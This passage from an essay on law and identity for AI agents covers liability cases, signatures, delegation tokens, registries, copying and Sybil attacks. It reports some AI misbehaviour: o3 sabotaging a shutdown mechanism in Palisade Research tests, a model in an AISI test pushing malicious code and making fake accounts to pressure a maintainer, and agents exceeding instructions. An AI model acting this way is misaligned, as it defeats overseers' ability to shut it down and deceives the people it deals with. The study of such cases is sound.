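Companies have also tried to avoid attribution by treating their software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot indicated that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that said the opposite. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

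The small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The airline gave no reasons for its argument and did not produce the contract terms on which it relied. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information that someone reasonably relies on, and the tribunal did not decide that a chatbot can make a contract. Still, its reasoning makes it hard for a company to argue that it is responsible for its web pages but not for what its chatbot tells customers.

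California has since barred a related defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force from January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable or that someone else was at fault. Article 10 of the Model Law similarly provides that using an automated system does not, by itself, excuse a party for breaking a legal rule. UNCITRAL explains that this includes breaking a contract.

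The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also cover software that changes after it is sold. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning. But these rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury and damage to private property, so a manufacturer with 9,000 unwanted brackets would need a different claim.

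### Does a shopping agent enter as its user?

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about a customer's software, whereas in the chatbot case a company tried to distance itself from its own. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that the assistant was accessing its site without permission and passing for an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that the assistant works for the customer and so has the customer's permission to be there.

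In March 2026 the judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. She found that the assistant probably had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

If Perplexity is right, a shopping agent enters a shop as its user, and the shop has little more reason to object to it than to the user's keyboard. If Amazon is right, the agent is a separate visitor, and the shop can turn it away even if the customer sent it. The agent still would not be a separate party to the sale, because the customer would be the buyer of anything it ordered. Amazon is also suing Perplexity, not Comet. The case is about identity and access, so it could change how agents have to be identified without changing who owes the price.

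### Where attribution strains

The existing rules work well when a known company uses software for an obvious purpose and the software does roughly what the company wanted, but less well when the software does something very strange. Suppose the purchasing agent offers the supplier the factory's confidential designs in return for a discount. Article 7 of the Model Law would still attribute the offer to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's best hope would be a rule like Article 8, which applies only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the offer.

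That condition may become harder to meet. Blycha and colleagues argue that, in the law of negligence, harm is foreseeable if its general kind is foreseeable, even when nobody could have predicted the details. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a company that deploys one should expect some trouble of this kind. If courts took the same view of contracts, manufacturers would find it difficult to call their agents' mistakes unexpected. But the same incidents should make suppliers more suspicious of odd orders, so it isn't obvious which side would gain.

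A chain of agents can make it unclear whose contract it is. Suppose a manufacturer's agent asks a broker's agent to find 1,000 brackets, and the broker's agent sets three more agents to work, each of which orders 1,000 from a different supplier. The factors that UNCITRAL lists now support different answers, because the manufacturer was supposed to benefit but the broker controlled the agents that placed the orders. The Model Law does not change the law of agency or deal with claims between the user of a system and the firm that supplies it. A court could work out who authorised what, but only months later and from several firms' records. Blycha and colleagues also discuss cases in which agents from different companies cooperate to fix prices, perhaps without being asked to. They cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which an American court in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening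 software had acted as an employer's agent. Responsibility may therefore extend to suppliers of software as well as its users, though the alleged agent in that case was the company, not its program.

Attribution is weakest when nobody can find the principal. Someone could set up a purchasing agent under a false name, give it some cryptocurrency, pay for a year's computing and disappear. In law, the agent's contracts would still belong to that person. A credential naming the principal would help only if the supplier had asked for it before shipping. Blycha and colleagues also worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves, which might keep trading after humans stopped directing them. A supplier who shipped brackets on credit to an agent with nobody behind it would have nobody to bill, and the American Act would be of little use, because it defines a transaction as something that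 takes place between two or more persons.

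## How can a device or agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

A bracket supplier can protect itself against an order that nobody is responsible for by asking, before it ships, for proof of which agent placed the order and for whom the agent was acting. Engineers have tools for proving both, most of which they developed for websites, bank cards and company networks. Each tool proves something fairly narrow, and people often assume it proves more.

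### Keys and signatures

A password is a poor way for a machine to identify itself, because the machine has to reveal the password to use it, and anyone who sees it can then use it too. API keys, the strings of characters that programs send to identify themselves to other systems, have the same weakness. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an API key doesn't prove who is using it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

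A digital signature avoids the problem. The machine keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. In the kind of system that electric cars use for charging, the private key is a very large number, d. The public key is a point on a curve, Q = dG, which a computer finds by adding together d copies of a fixed point G. Shortcuts make this almost instant, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from Q to d with existing computers.

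The supplier's system checks the purchasing agent's identity by sending it a new random number each time. The agent's software signs the number with the private key, and the supplier's system checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is always new, an eavesdropper can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. The agent can sign an order in the same way. If someone then changed 1,000 brackets to 10,000 in transit, the signature would no longer match.

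A valid signature proves that whatever produced it could use the private key. It doesn't name the signer, show what was using the key, or rule out other copies of the key. If the manufacturer replaces the AI model, the new model can sign with the old key. So can an employee who logs in to the server and types an order by hand, or a thief who has copied the key. The supplier sees a valid signature each time, so signatures made with the same key are not evidence that the same software, or any particular intention, was behind two orders.

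### Certificates

The supplier still has to find out whose key it is. A certificate is one kind of credential, meaning a signed digital statement about its holder that others can check. It states that a public key belongs to a named holder until a certain date, and is signed by a trusted organisation called a certificate authority. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a "root" authority whose key is already in the supplier's software. The software checks each signature in the chain, and should also check whether an authority has revoked any of the certificates.

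The supplier now knows that an authority has linked this key to the manufacturer's name. How far the supplier can rely on that link depends on the authority. The most basic website certificates show only that the applicant controlled a web address, and a swindler can easily get one for his own address. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verifiability from accuracy for this reason. A recipient may be able to confirm who issued a credential and that nobody has altered it, even if the issuer got the facts wrong. A certificate in the manufacturer's name also doesn't show that the manufacturer can pay, or that it has allowed this agent to buy brackets.

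### Sealed keys and attestation

Anyone who breaks into a computer can copy a private key from an ordinary file. Makers of cars, phones and servers therefore often include a secure chip that creates a private key and never releases it. Software sends the chip something to sign and gets back only the signature. Unless someone has broken the chip's defences, the signature proves that this particular hardware was involved. But the chip signs whatever the software submits, so criminals who took over the factory's server could use the key to order brackets until someone locked them out, even though they could not copy it.

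Attestation also lets the supplier check the machine's software. As the machine starts up, the chip records a fingerprint of each program before it runs. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the program's code, and it changes if the code changes. When the supplier asks for evidence, the chip signs the fingerprints together with a new random number, and the supplier compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions. A match proves that the machine loaded those versions, but not that they are free of faults or that nobody has interfered with them while they were running.

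This is more useful for a car's charging software, which does much the same thing every night, than for an AI agent. In principle, the fingerprints could cover the AI model and so reveal if it was replaced overnight. But an agent's actions also depend on its instructions and what it reads as it works, so two agents with identical fingerprints might place very different orders. The model also often runs on another firm's computers, where the manufacturer's chip cannot inspect it.

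The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests identifying agents with SPIFFE, an existing framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. It leaves open whether organisations should tie an agent's identity to specific hardware. Some suppliers already sell hardware checks as an extra. For example, hardware monitoring is optional on a platform from the chip designer Nvidia (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

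### What the charging station learns

Plug and Charge, a feature of the international standard ISO 15118, uses keys and certificates to let an electric car start charging without a card or an app. The car that charges at three in the morning could use it.

1. When the carmaker builds the car, it installs a certificate that identifies the car.
2. The owner takes out a charging contract. The contract provider issues a certificate with the contract's account number on it, and the car downloads it.
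3. At the charging station, the car checks the station's own certificate and the two set up an encrypted connection.
4. The car sends the contract certificate. The station replies with a random number, which the car signs with the contract's private key.
5. The station checks the signature and the certificates, usually confirms with the provider that the contract is still valid, and turns on the power.

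The provider then bills the contract holder. In the 2014 version of the standard, the certificate that the station relies on for payment identifies a contract rather than the car. The carmaker's certificate is mainly there to ensure that the contract certificate reaches the right car.

The difference matters when the person using the car isn't the contract holder. If the owner sells the car and forgets to cancel the contract, the car will keep signing correctly, and the seller will be billed for the buyer's electricity until somebody notices. With a company car, the contract holder may be the driver's employer. If a payment fails, the car owes nothing, even though it authenticated itself correctly. The station's operator will seek the money from the contract provider, and the provider will seek it from the contract holder.

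In the 2014 version, the provider, or a firm working for it, also generates the contract's private key outside the car and sends it in a form that only the right car can decrypt. The provider or firm has therefore held the key, at least briefly, and a contract holder who disputed a bill might reasonably ask what happened to that copy.

A simpler method, Autocharge, recognises a car by a fixed number that the car's communications hardware transmits. It needs no certificates, but the number does not prove the car's identity, because anyone who learns it can build a device that transmits it too.

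### Permission that a supplier can check

A purchasing agent might buy almost anything, whereas a charging contract covers one kind of purchase, so a supplier dealing with the agent needs evidence of its authority as well as its identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes providing this evidence by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the widely used standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their airline bookings.

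One design uses three signed digital records, called tokens. A user token identifies the person delegating. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities. A delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for that user, when the permission expires and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The service that verifies the user's login, such as Google, also keeps the agent's registration, so a supplier can check the tokens there.

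Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager signs a delegation token that lets the agent order up to 1,000 brackets a month from three named suppliers until 31 December. When the order for 10,000 arrives, the supplier's system can check it against the token and reject it. This would solve the problem Blycha and colleagues found with the two payment agents, neither of which could read the other's limits.

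A delegation check might also change who wins in court. South and colleagues expect suppliers to rely less on apparent authority, the rule that can bind a principal to a deal because the agent reasonably seemed to have permission. A supplier that could have read the limit of 1,000 and shipped 10,000 anyway would struggle to argue that it was misled. They also compare a delegation check to the error-catching procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. By that comparison, if only the supplier skipped an agreed check, it might be unable to enforce the order.

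The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. A supplier's system can't check an order against an instruction like "buy enough brackets for the month". South and colleagues recommend writing the limits as structured rules about which resources an agent may use, and treating instructions in ordinary language as guidance. A language model can draft the rules from a manager's instructions, and the manager then approves them. South and colleagues admit that the model may mistranslate the instructions and that the manager may miss the mistake. But a fixed limit still applies if a hostile web page tricks the agent into trying to exceed it, as long as whoever controls the resource enforces the limit.

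Another safeguard would be to have the manager approve every unusual order. But NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and compares this to a known attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one. If the manager did this, the log would record a human approval for an order that no one had really considered.

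Permissions are harder to control when agents delegate to other agents. In the earlier example, a broker's agent set three more agents to work on an order for 1,000 brackets. Each step could have its own signed permission, and engineers generally want each permission to be at least as narrow as the one before it. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to carry permissions along a chain in this way. But the three agents could each hold a valid permission for 1,000 brackets and order 3,000 between them. To prevent that, someone has to keep a running total that all three must check. Likewise, withdrawing a permission works only if the agents or suppliers at the end of the chain check that it is still valid before they act.

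NIST says that people commonly give an agent their own password instead, and that this undermines accountability because a business may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. For companies, NIST prefers to treat each agent as a separate entity with its own identifier and credentials, linked to the identity of the user or system operating it. In an example close to the bracket case, Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes a company that registers a procurement agent with its own cryptographic identity, a defined set of permissions and the procurement director as its human owner.

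### Agent IDs and registries

A supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer may want to know more than the agent's permissions. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuing session with it. They chose the instance because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would consist of a unique identifier with attached information such as safety documents, past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance had created.

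An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Preventing the third attack requires a way to bind the ID to what the agent sends. One proposal is to adapt a standard that photographers and publishers use to record where content came from.

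In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, perhaps through different AI companies. The phone company records each agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also run agents privately without IDs unless the phone company required them. They recommend limited experiments and think services should remain open to agents without IDs.

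The registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe, whose identifiers work like licence plates, is meant more for finding someone to hold responsible. An agent's principal registers it with a third party and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". *Pairwise* ordinarily means that the agent shows a different identifier to each business it deals with, so a bracket supplier and a steel supplier could not tell from comparing records that they had the same customer.

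The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, listing its principal, its authority, the AI models it uses and the results of tests on them. Hadfield and colleagues would let each business decide how much to check. A shop selling a kettle might ignore identity, while a supplier shipping 1,000 brackets on credit might confirm that the agent is registered and ask about its spending limit. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details in escrow and release them only through legal process, if the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start such a system with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

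A registry that can trace any agent to its principal puts privacy at risk, because thieves, competitors and governments would all like to see its records. Chan and colleagues warn that even an ID with no name attached could expose a user, because the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify someone. They also worry that businesses will rank users by what their agents have done and unfairly turn some users away. In the design South and colleagues propose, the login service could track a person's agents across websites.

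South and colleagues discuss credentials that would let an agent reveal only one fact, such as that its principal is a registered company, without sending each check through a central login service. However, developers would have to do more work to make these credentials as easy to renew and revoke as ordinary logins.

Protecting privacy also makes the identifier less useful. If an agent shows every supplier a different number, suppliers cannot pool their experience, and an agent that cheats one of them looks new to the next. The registry could keep a combined record and release a summary, but it would then hold even more information about everyone's purchases. Escrow has a similar drawback, because a supplier owed £200 is unlikely to start legal proceedings to identify the debtor. In practice, the principal might be anonymous for small debts.

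*AICID* (2026), by contrast, describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Its proposed records would include the AI model's version, the human operator and public references to the AI system's work. This suits science, where people generally want credit and readers want to know whom to question. A manufacturer would have good reason not to publish its agents' work this way, since competitors could learn what it was buying and from whom.

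Designs of this kind help little if the registry accepts false names or if suppliers deal with unregistered agents. A single principal might also register a thousand agents and present them as unrelated, a problem related to the copying of software.

### Who pays under the new payment schemes?

Payment companies have an immediate reason to care about identity because they handle disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on "mandates", credentials that record what a user has approved. If the user is present, the merchant signs a list of the goods and the price, and the user signs to accept it. If the user will be away, they can sign instructions in advance, such as "buy one kettle for less than £40". Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

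The mandates provide evidence for a dispute. A shopper who signed for ten kettles will have trouble blaming the agent. If the shopper signed for one and the agent bought ten, the records will show the difference, but the protocol leaves existing payment rules and contracts to determine whether the merchant, the bank or the agent's supplier bears the loss.

Forkast dates Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to October 2025 and describes it as a way to verify AI agents that make payments. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a key that the shop can look up, so the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. The signature applies only to that shop and expires within minutes, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The agent can also pass on information that helps the shop recognise the customer, but its signature doesn't prove that the customer wanted what the agent orders. The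 payment comes from the customer's card, and disputes go through the card system.

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, went into use on the main network in January 2026. It registers an agent as a token on a public ledger, with a link to a description of the agent and how to contact it. Clients can leave feedback, and others can record checks on the agent's work. The token's owner is whoever controls a particular blockchain address, and need not give a name. Owners can transfer the token, so someone could buy an agent's registration along with its good reviews. Leibo and colleagues suggested making identities non-transferable to prevent this.

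| | Does it identify the agent? | Does it identify the user? | Who pays when something goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Partly: it records that an agent took part, and leaves most checks on the agent to other systems | Yes, through signed mandates | Existing payment rules decide, with the mandates as evidence |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, as an agent on an approved list | It can, if the agent passes on customer information | The cardholder at first, then whoever loses the card dispute |
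| ERC-8004 | Yes, by its registration | Not necessarily: the owner may be only a blockchain address | The standard does not cover payment, so any separate contract or deposit decides |

Under the two card-friendly schemes, a supplier will usually have a claim against a person or company, or access to a dispute process. With ERC-8004, it may have only an address. Leibo and colleagues see cryptographic addresses as one way to keep dealing with agents whose owners nobody can find. An address would let a supplier contact such an agent and look up its record, but to recover a loss, the supplier would still need money it could collect. Hadfield and colleagues regard cryptocurrencies as especially risky because they lack an identity system and a way to reverse payments. They suggest that AI companies could train agents not to use cryptocurrencies without explicit human instruction.

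### NIST's unfinished work

None of these schemes is yet a general standard for agent identity. NIST is working towards practical guidance through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The centre published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until April. Booth and colleagues asked basic questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link that action to a human's approval. The NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the announcement of a November conference session.

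In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They apply to everyone, including agents. In October the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out general principles. NCCoE's project on agents, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has not settled its scope. According to its web page, the project is still soliciting comments and has not decided whether to produce a laboratory demonstration or something else. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) Federal agencies themselves have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

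The concept paper also limits the initial work to agents inside an organisation, where it can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, and possibly those that serve individuals or the public, for later. For consumers, NIST says that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user. The manufacturer could use NIST's first guidance to manage its own purchasing agent, but a supplier receiving an order from a stranger's agent would have to wait for later guidance.

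## What exactly is being identified when software can be copied?

A registry that gives the purchasing agent an identifier has to decide what the identifier belongs to, because the agent may not be a single thing, even if the manufacturer's staff talk about it as one. Suppose it runs on a language model that thousands of other companies also use. Every morning the factory's server starts four copies of the agent, one each for brackets, steel, paint and packaging, and each copy runs on whichever rented chips are free. The copies share a file of notes on past orders and buy through one account. If the bracket copy cheats a supplier, the supplier might want to blacklist any of at least six things.

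### Six candidates

A trained language model is a large file of numbers. A computer that loads the file and uses it to produce output is running an instance of the model. A conversation is the record of inputs and outputs that the software feeds back into the model at each step. Most agents also have tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and a memory that outlasts any one conversation. Other people deal with the agent through an account. Several instances may work together on one job.

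| Candidate | Does it last? | Can others tell it from its copies? | What would a penalty reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes, as long as someone keeps the file | No, the copies are identical | Every customer using the model |
| Running instance | Often only for seconds or minutes | Only the company hosting it can, from its logs | Very little, since the job can move to another machine |
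| Conversation | Until someone deletes the record | Yes, once the records differ, though anyone holding a record can duplicate it | The progress of one job |
| Instance with memory and tools | Possibly for years | Only if someone keeps track of the copies | Its notes and access, unless there is a backup |
| Account | As long as the provider keeps it open | Yes, but several agents can share it | The account's balance and reputation, and so mainly its owner |
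| Group of cooperating instances | As long as the job does | It is often unclear who belongs to the group | Whichever members someone can find |

People usually name the model when they say which AI did something, but banning it would mostly affect customers who had nothing to do with the brackets. The running instance is too narrow a target. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that a provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and that one chip can handle many conversations at once. Switching off the chip that produced the bracket order would interrupt other people's conversations while the purchasing job continued elsewhere.

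The instance with its memory and tools is probably closest to what the factory's staff mean by "the purchasing agent", because it has a history that affects what it does next. But the staff can copy its notes to another server and start a second agent with the same history, or wipe the notes after a scandal and restore them a week later. The account is the easiest of the six to penalise, but the least useful for identifying what is placing the orders.

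### What we talk to

Philosophers have been arguing about these candidates for a different reason. Chatbot users feel that they are talking to something, and it is hard to say what. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, answers that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, which he calls a thread. According to the definition quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a thread is a series of instances in which the system passes each new instance the conversation so far. The thread survives a change of hardware and even a change of model. The model can change without the user noticing, because some services send easy messages to one model and hard ones to another.

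According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no individual persists through a conversation, because all that connects its steps is the transcript and the similar weights (the numbers in the model's file) that process it. They reply that Birch has overlooked most of the connections, since a model chooses its next word using stored results from its processing of all the earlier words, as well as the words themselves. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token (a word or part of a word) draws on 64,000 of these links, because 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers look back at 100 earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour counting one individual for each model in a conversation, so switching models would introduce a new individual.

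Congdon doubts that even the thread is a clear unit. He points out that one could in principle alternate between two companies' models word by word, and expects the answers would still make sense. He also notes that a user can end the apparent personality at any moment by telling the model to behave like a Python interpreter, and it is hard to say that the same character is still there as the conversation continues.

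Beckmann and Butlin also treat characters as serious candidates. Developers train a model to play a particular assistant, and researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to such personas. Users already rely on something like this. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that an average user may feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without knowing what an instance or a thread is. A bracket supplier might likewise come to recognise the purchasing agent by its polite haggling and its habit of asking about delivery dates. But the factory's competitors may have agents with exactly the same manner, so manner alone would not tell the supplier which company's agent it was dealing with.

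A supplier giving credit needs to deal with something that will still exist when the invoice is due. On Chalmers's view, which may well be right about what we talk to, a purchasing agent that opens a new conversation for every order is a new thread each time. Two years of sensible orders would then have come from dozens of threads that have all ended. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a single way of counting may not suit every purpose.

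### One debtor becomes two

Copying causes a problem for every candidate because two copies, B and C, cannot both be the same thing as the original, A. If they were, they would also be the same thing as each other, but they are different, since one can be ordering brackets while the other orders paint.

Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, assuming each half could carry his memories and character. Two people wake up who both remember his childhood and intend to carry out his plans. They can't both be him, because there are two of them, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. Yet it seems wrong to say that he has died, because most people would say he had survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and it is hard to see how the success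 of the other could kill him.

Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is the continuity of memory, intention and character, and one person can have that with two successors. (Locke's account has trouble here, because both people would be conscious of the man's past actions as their own.)

If the law let an agent owe money in its own name, copying the agent would make it unclear who owed its debts. Suppose an agent that owed a supplier $1,000 was copied, along with its notes. If each copy owed $1,000, the supplier could collect twice. If each owed $500, the supplier would have to pursue two debtors, and one of them might have no money. The law could instead make each copy liable for the whole debt until the supplier had received $1,000 in total, as it often does with business partners.

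Copying an agent creates a harder problem if a customer owes it $1,000, because both copies have equally good records of the deal and the customer needs a rule about which to pay. Agents might also merge. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls possible AI persons that could divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters", and argues that they would upset familiar moral thinking. Merging would also make it harder for lenders to judge credit, since an agent with a good record could merge with one that was deep in debt.

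Companies also split and merge, and the law has rules for dividing what they own and owe. But those rules depend on somebody registering the split, and anyone with access to an agent's files can copy it secretly. Copying an agent does not copy the money in its account. That is a reason to attach the debt to a fund, much as Roman law did with Stichus, rather than to any particular copy.

### A car has one body

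The electric car is easier to identify because it can't be in two places. It remains a single car even if its owner installs new software and then sells it.

A car has one body, but its software can be changed or copied. If an update makes the car start drawing more power than it reports, its five-year clean record belongs to software it no longer runs. If ten thousand cars received the same update, seizing one leaves the fault in the other 9,999. A creditor securing a debt needs to identify the car, but stopping the fault requires identifying the software version.

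Both of them can at least start with the chassis number and look up the rest. They can do the same for the purchasing agent only if somebody has created an identifier and kept a record of what it referred to at the time.

### Seventeen copies and a defence contractor

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how quickly the record can become confused. An app offers to speed up your slow home internet, and you tap "Yes". The agent, a future version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies test the network, and others consult a service built on a model from the GPT family. Small, cheap agents running Qwen, a Chinese open-source model, examine your router and look for nearby access points, while your Alexa coordinates with all of them. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that your connection can be 60% better and offers the technical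 details, which you decline.

Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. Your network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a crime. You ask Claude what happened and learn that the Qwen agents consulted a network-mapping service called MeshBoost, and that an agent describing itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that agent. MeshBoost blames its users' data, the other systems all say they followed your instructions, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

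Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors this story involves. The answer could be one for each company's model, eighteen for the Claudes alone, or a single actor made up of everything that worked on the job.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. *Thin identity* is a link from an AI system's action to a responsible human or organisation. In the story, the FBI could use it to find out who was behind the agent that approved the route. The agent's name is little help, because many people use Claude and any program can call itself Claude. Perhaps a criminal had set up an agent to hijack home networks, and it tricked a Claude agent. Or perhaps nobody meant any harm and one of the companies was careless. Investigators can't work out who was at fault until they know whose agent did what. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the rules that make banks check who their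 customers are. The registries and signed permissions that engineers are now designing are mostly attempts to provide thin identity.

*Thick identity* distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues also want this kind of identity because they don't think holding humans liable will always be enough. The human may be dead, abroad or judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm. Even a solvent and careful user can't predict or check every decision an agent makes, and the agent would be of little use if they had to. Arbel and colleagues compare a legal system with only thin identity to one that could punish Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but couldn't punish the employee.

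To penalise agents directly, the law has to identify the right unit to penalise. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does and give Betty her money before a court can take it. The law then has to treat the twins as a single agent and penalise both.

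The factory's copies could be like either pair. If every copy has the goal of keeping the factory stocked, blocking the one that cheated achieves nothing, because another will place the next order. If each copy pursues only its own task, the paint copy may be indifferent to what happens to the bracket copy. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that the copies share a model. Arbel and colleagues give the example of two copies of Claude working for the same user, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and say it is difficult to predict whether they would cooperate or compete.

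Limited evidence bears on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a statement that this was the only copy of the model and that it would never run again, the models that had already been resisting shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a concern for themselves to their copies. That seems a lot to conclude from one added sentence, since the models may have been responding to the suggestion that the shutdown was permanent.

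The case for thin identity is strong, and people who disagree about almost everything else here tend to accept it. The case for thick identity also assumes that penalties would change what an agent does, which experiments would have to test, and that the boundaries between agents can be found. Arbel and colleagues admit that nobody can read an agent's goals from the numbers in its model, and that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. They would therefore let AI systems run companies that own property, and they expect systems with shared goals to group themselves around that property, so that courts wouldn't have to sort them. Thin identity is probably enough for the unpaid bracket supplier, provided that it leads to someone with money.

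### Fake crowds

Even a perfect way of counting agents would be of little use to a supplier who sees only names if one agent can have any number of them. Computer scientists call posing as many parties at once a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. The paper concerned peer-to-peer networks, in which many people's computers share work or storage with nobody in charge. Such a network might protect a file by keeping it on three computers chosen at random, so that no single owner can destroy it. If there are 100 honest computers and one hostile one, the hostile computer can hold at most one of the three copies. But if it pretends to be 900 computers, it has 90% of the names, and the chance that it holds all three copies is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

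Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. The network could try to make each participant prove that it is a separate machine, and Bazzi and Konjevod explain that Douceur considered tests of computing power, communication and storage. But participants have unequal resources, so a puzzle easy enough for an honest participant's laptop is easy enough for a data centre to solve a thousand times over. The tests also have to happen at the same time, or one machine could take them in turn under different names.

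In a market, the fake identities would usually pose as satisfied customers. A supplier's agent could create 40 buyers, record fake sales of brackets to them, and collect 40 excellent reviews. A purchasing agent comparing suppliers could not easily tell that the reviews were fake.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a security test in July 2026 in which a model, without a human telling it to, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, other agents working on the same challenge found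 and reused accounts that the first had left behind. The maintainer could therefore have mistaken several accounts for several people, or wrongly assumed that one account was always the same agent.

### The price of a new name

A cheat can also use names one after another. Suppose an agent selling brackets takes $400 from a buyer and ships nothing. Buyers will avoid the agent's name. If a new name that they trust costs $50, the seller is $350 ahead and can do the same thing next week.

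Now suppose that registration still costs $50, but buyers also pay any new seller $20 less than the usual price on each of its first 20 orders. A trusted name then costs $450, so a seller who cheats for $400 and has to replace its name loses $50 each time. But an honest newcomer has to pay the same $450, so a small firm that expected to make only $300 from the market will stay out.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when new names are free. In its model, a large number of players meet in random pairs over many rounds. Each player in a pair gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Some players leave after each round, and newcomers replace them.

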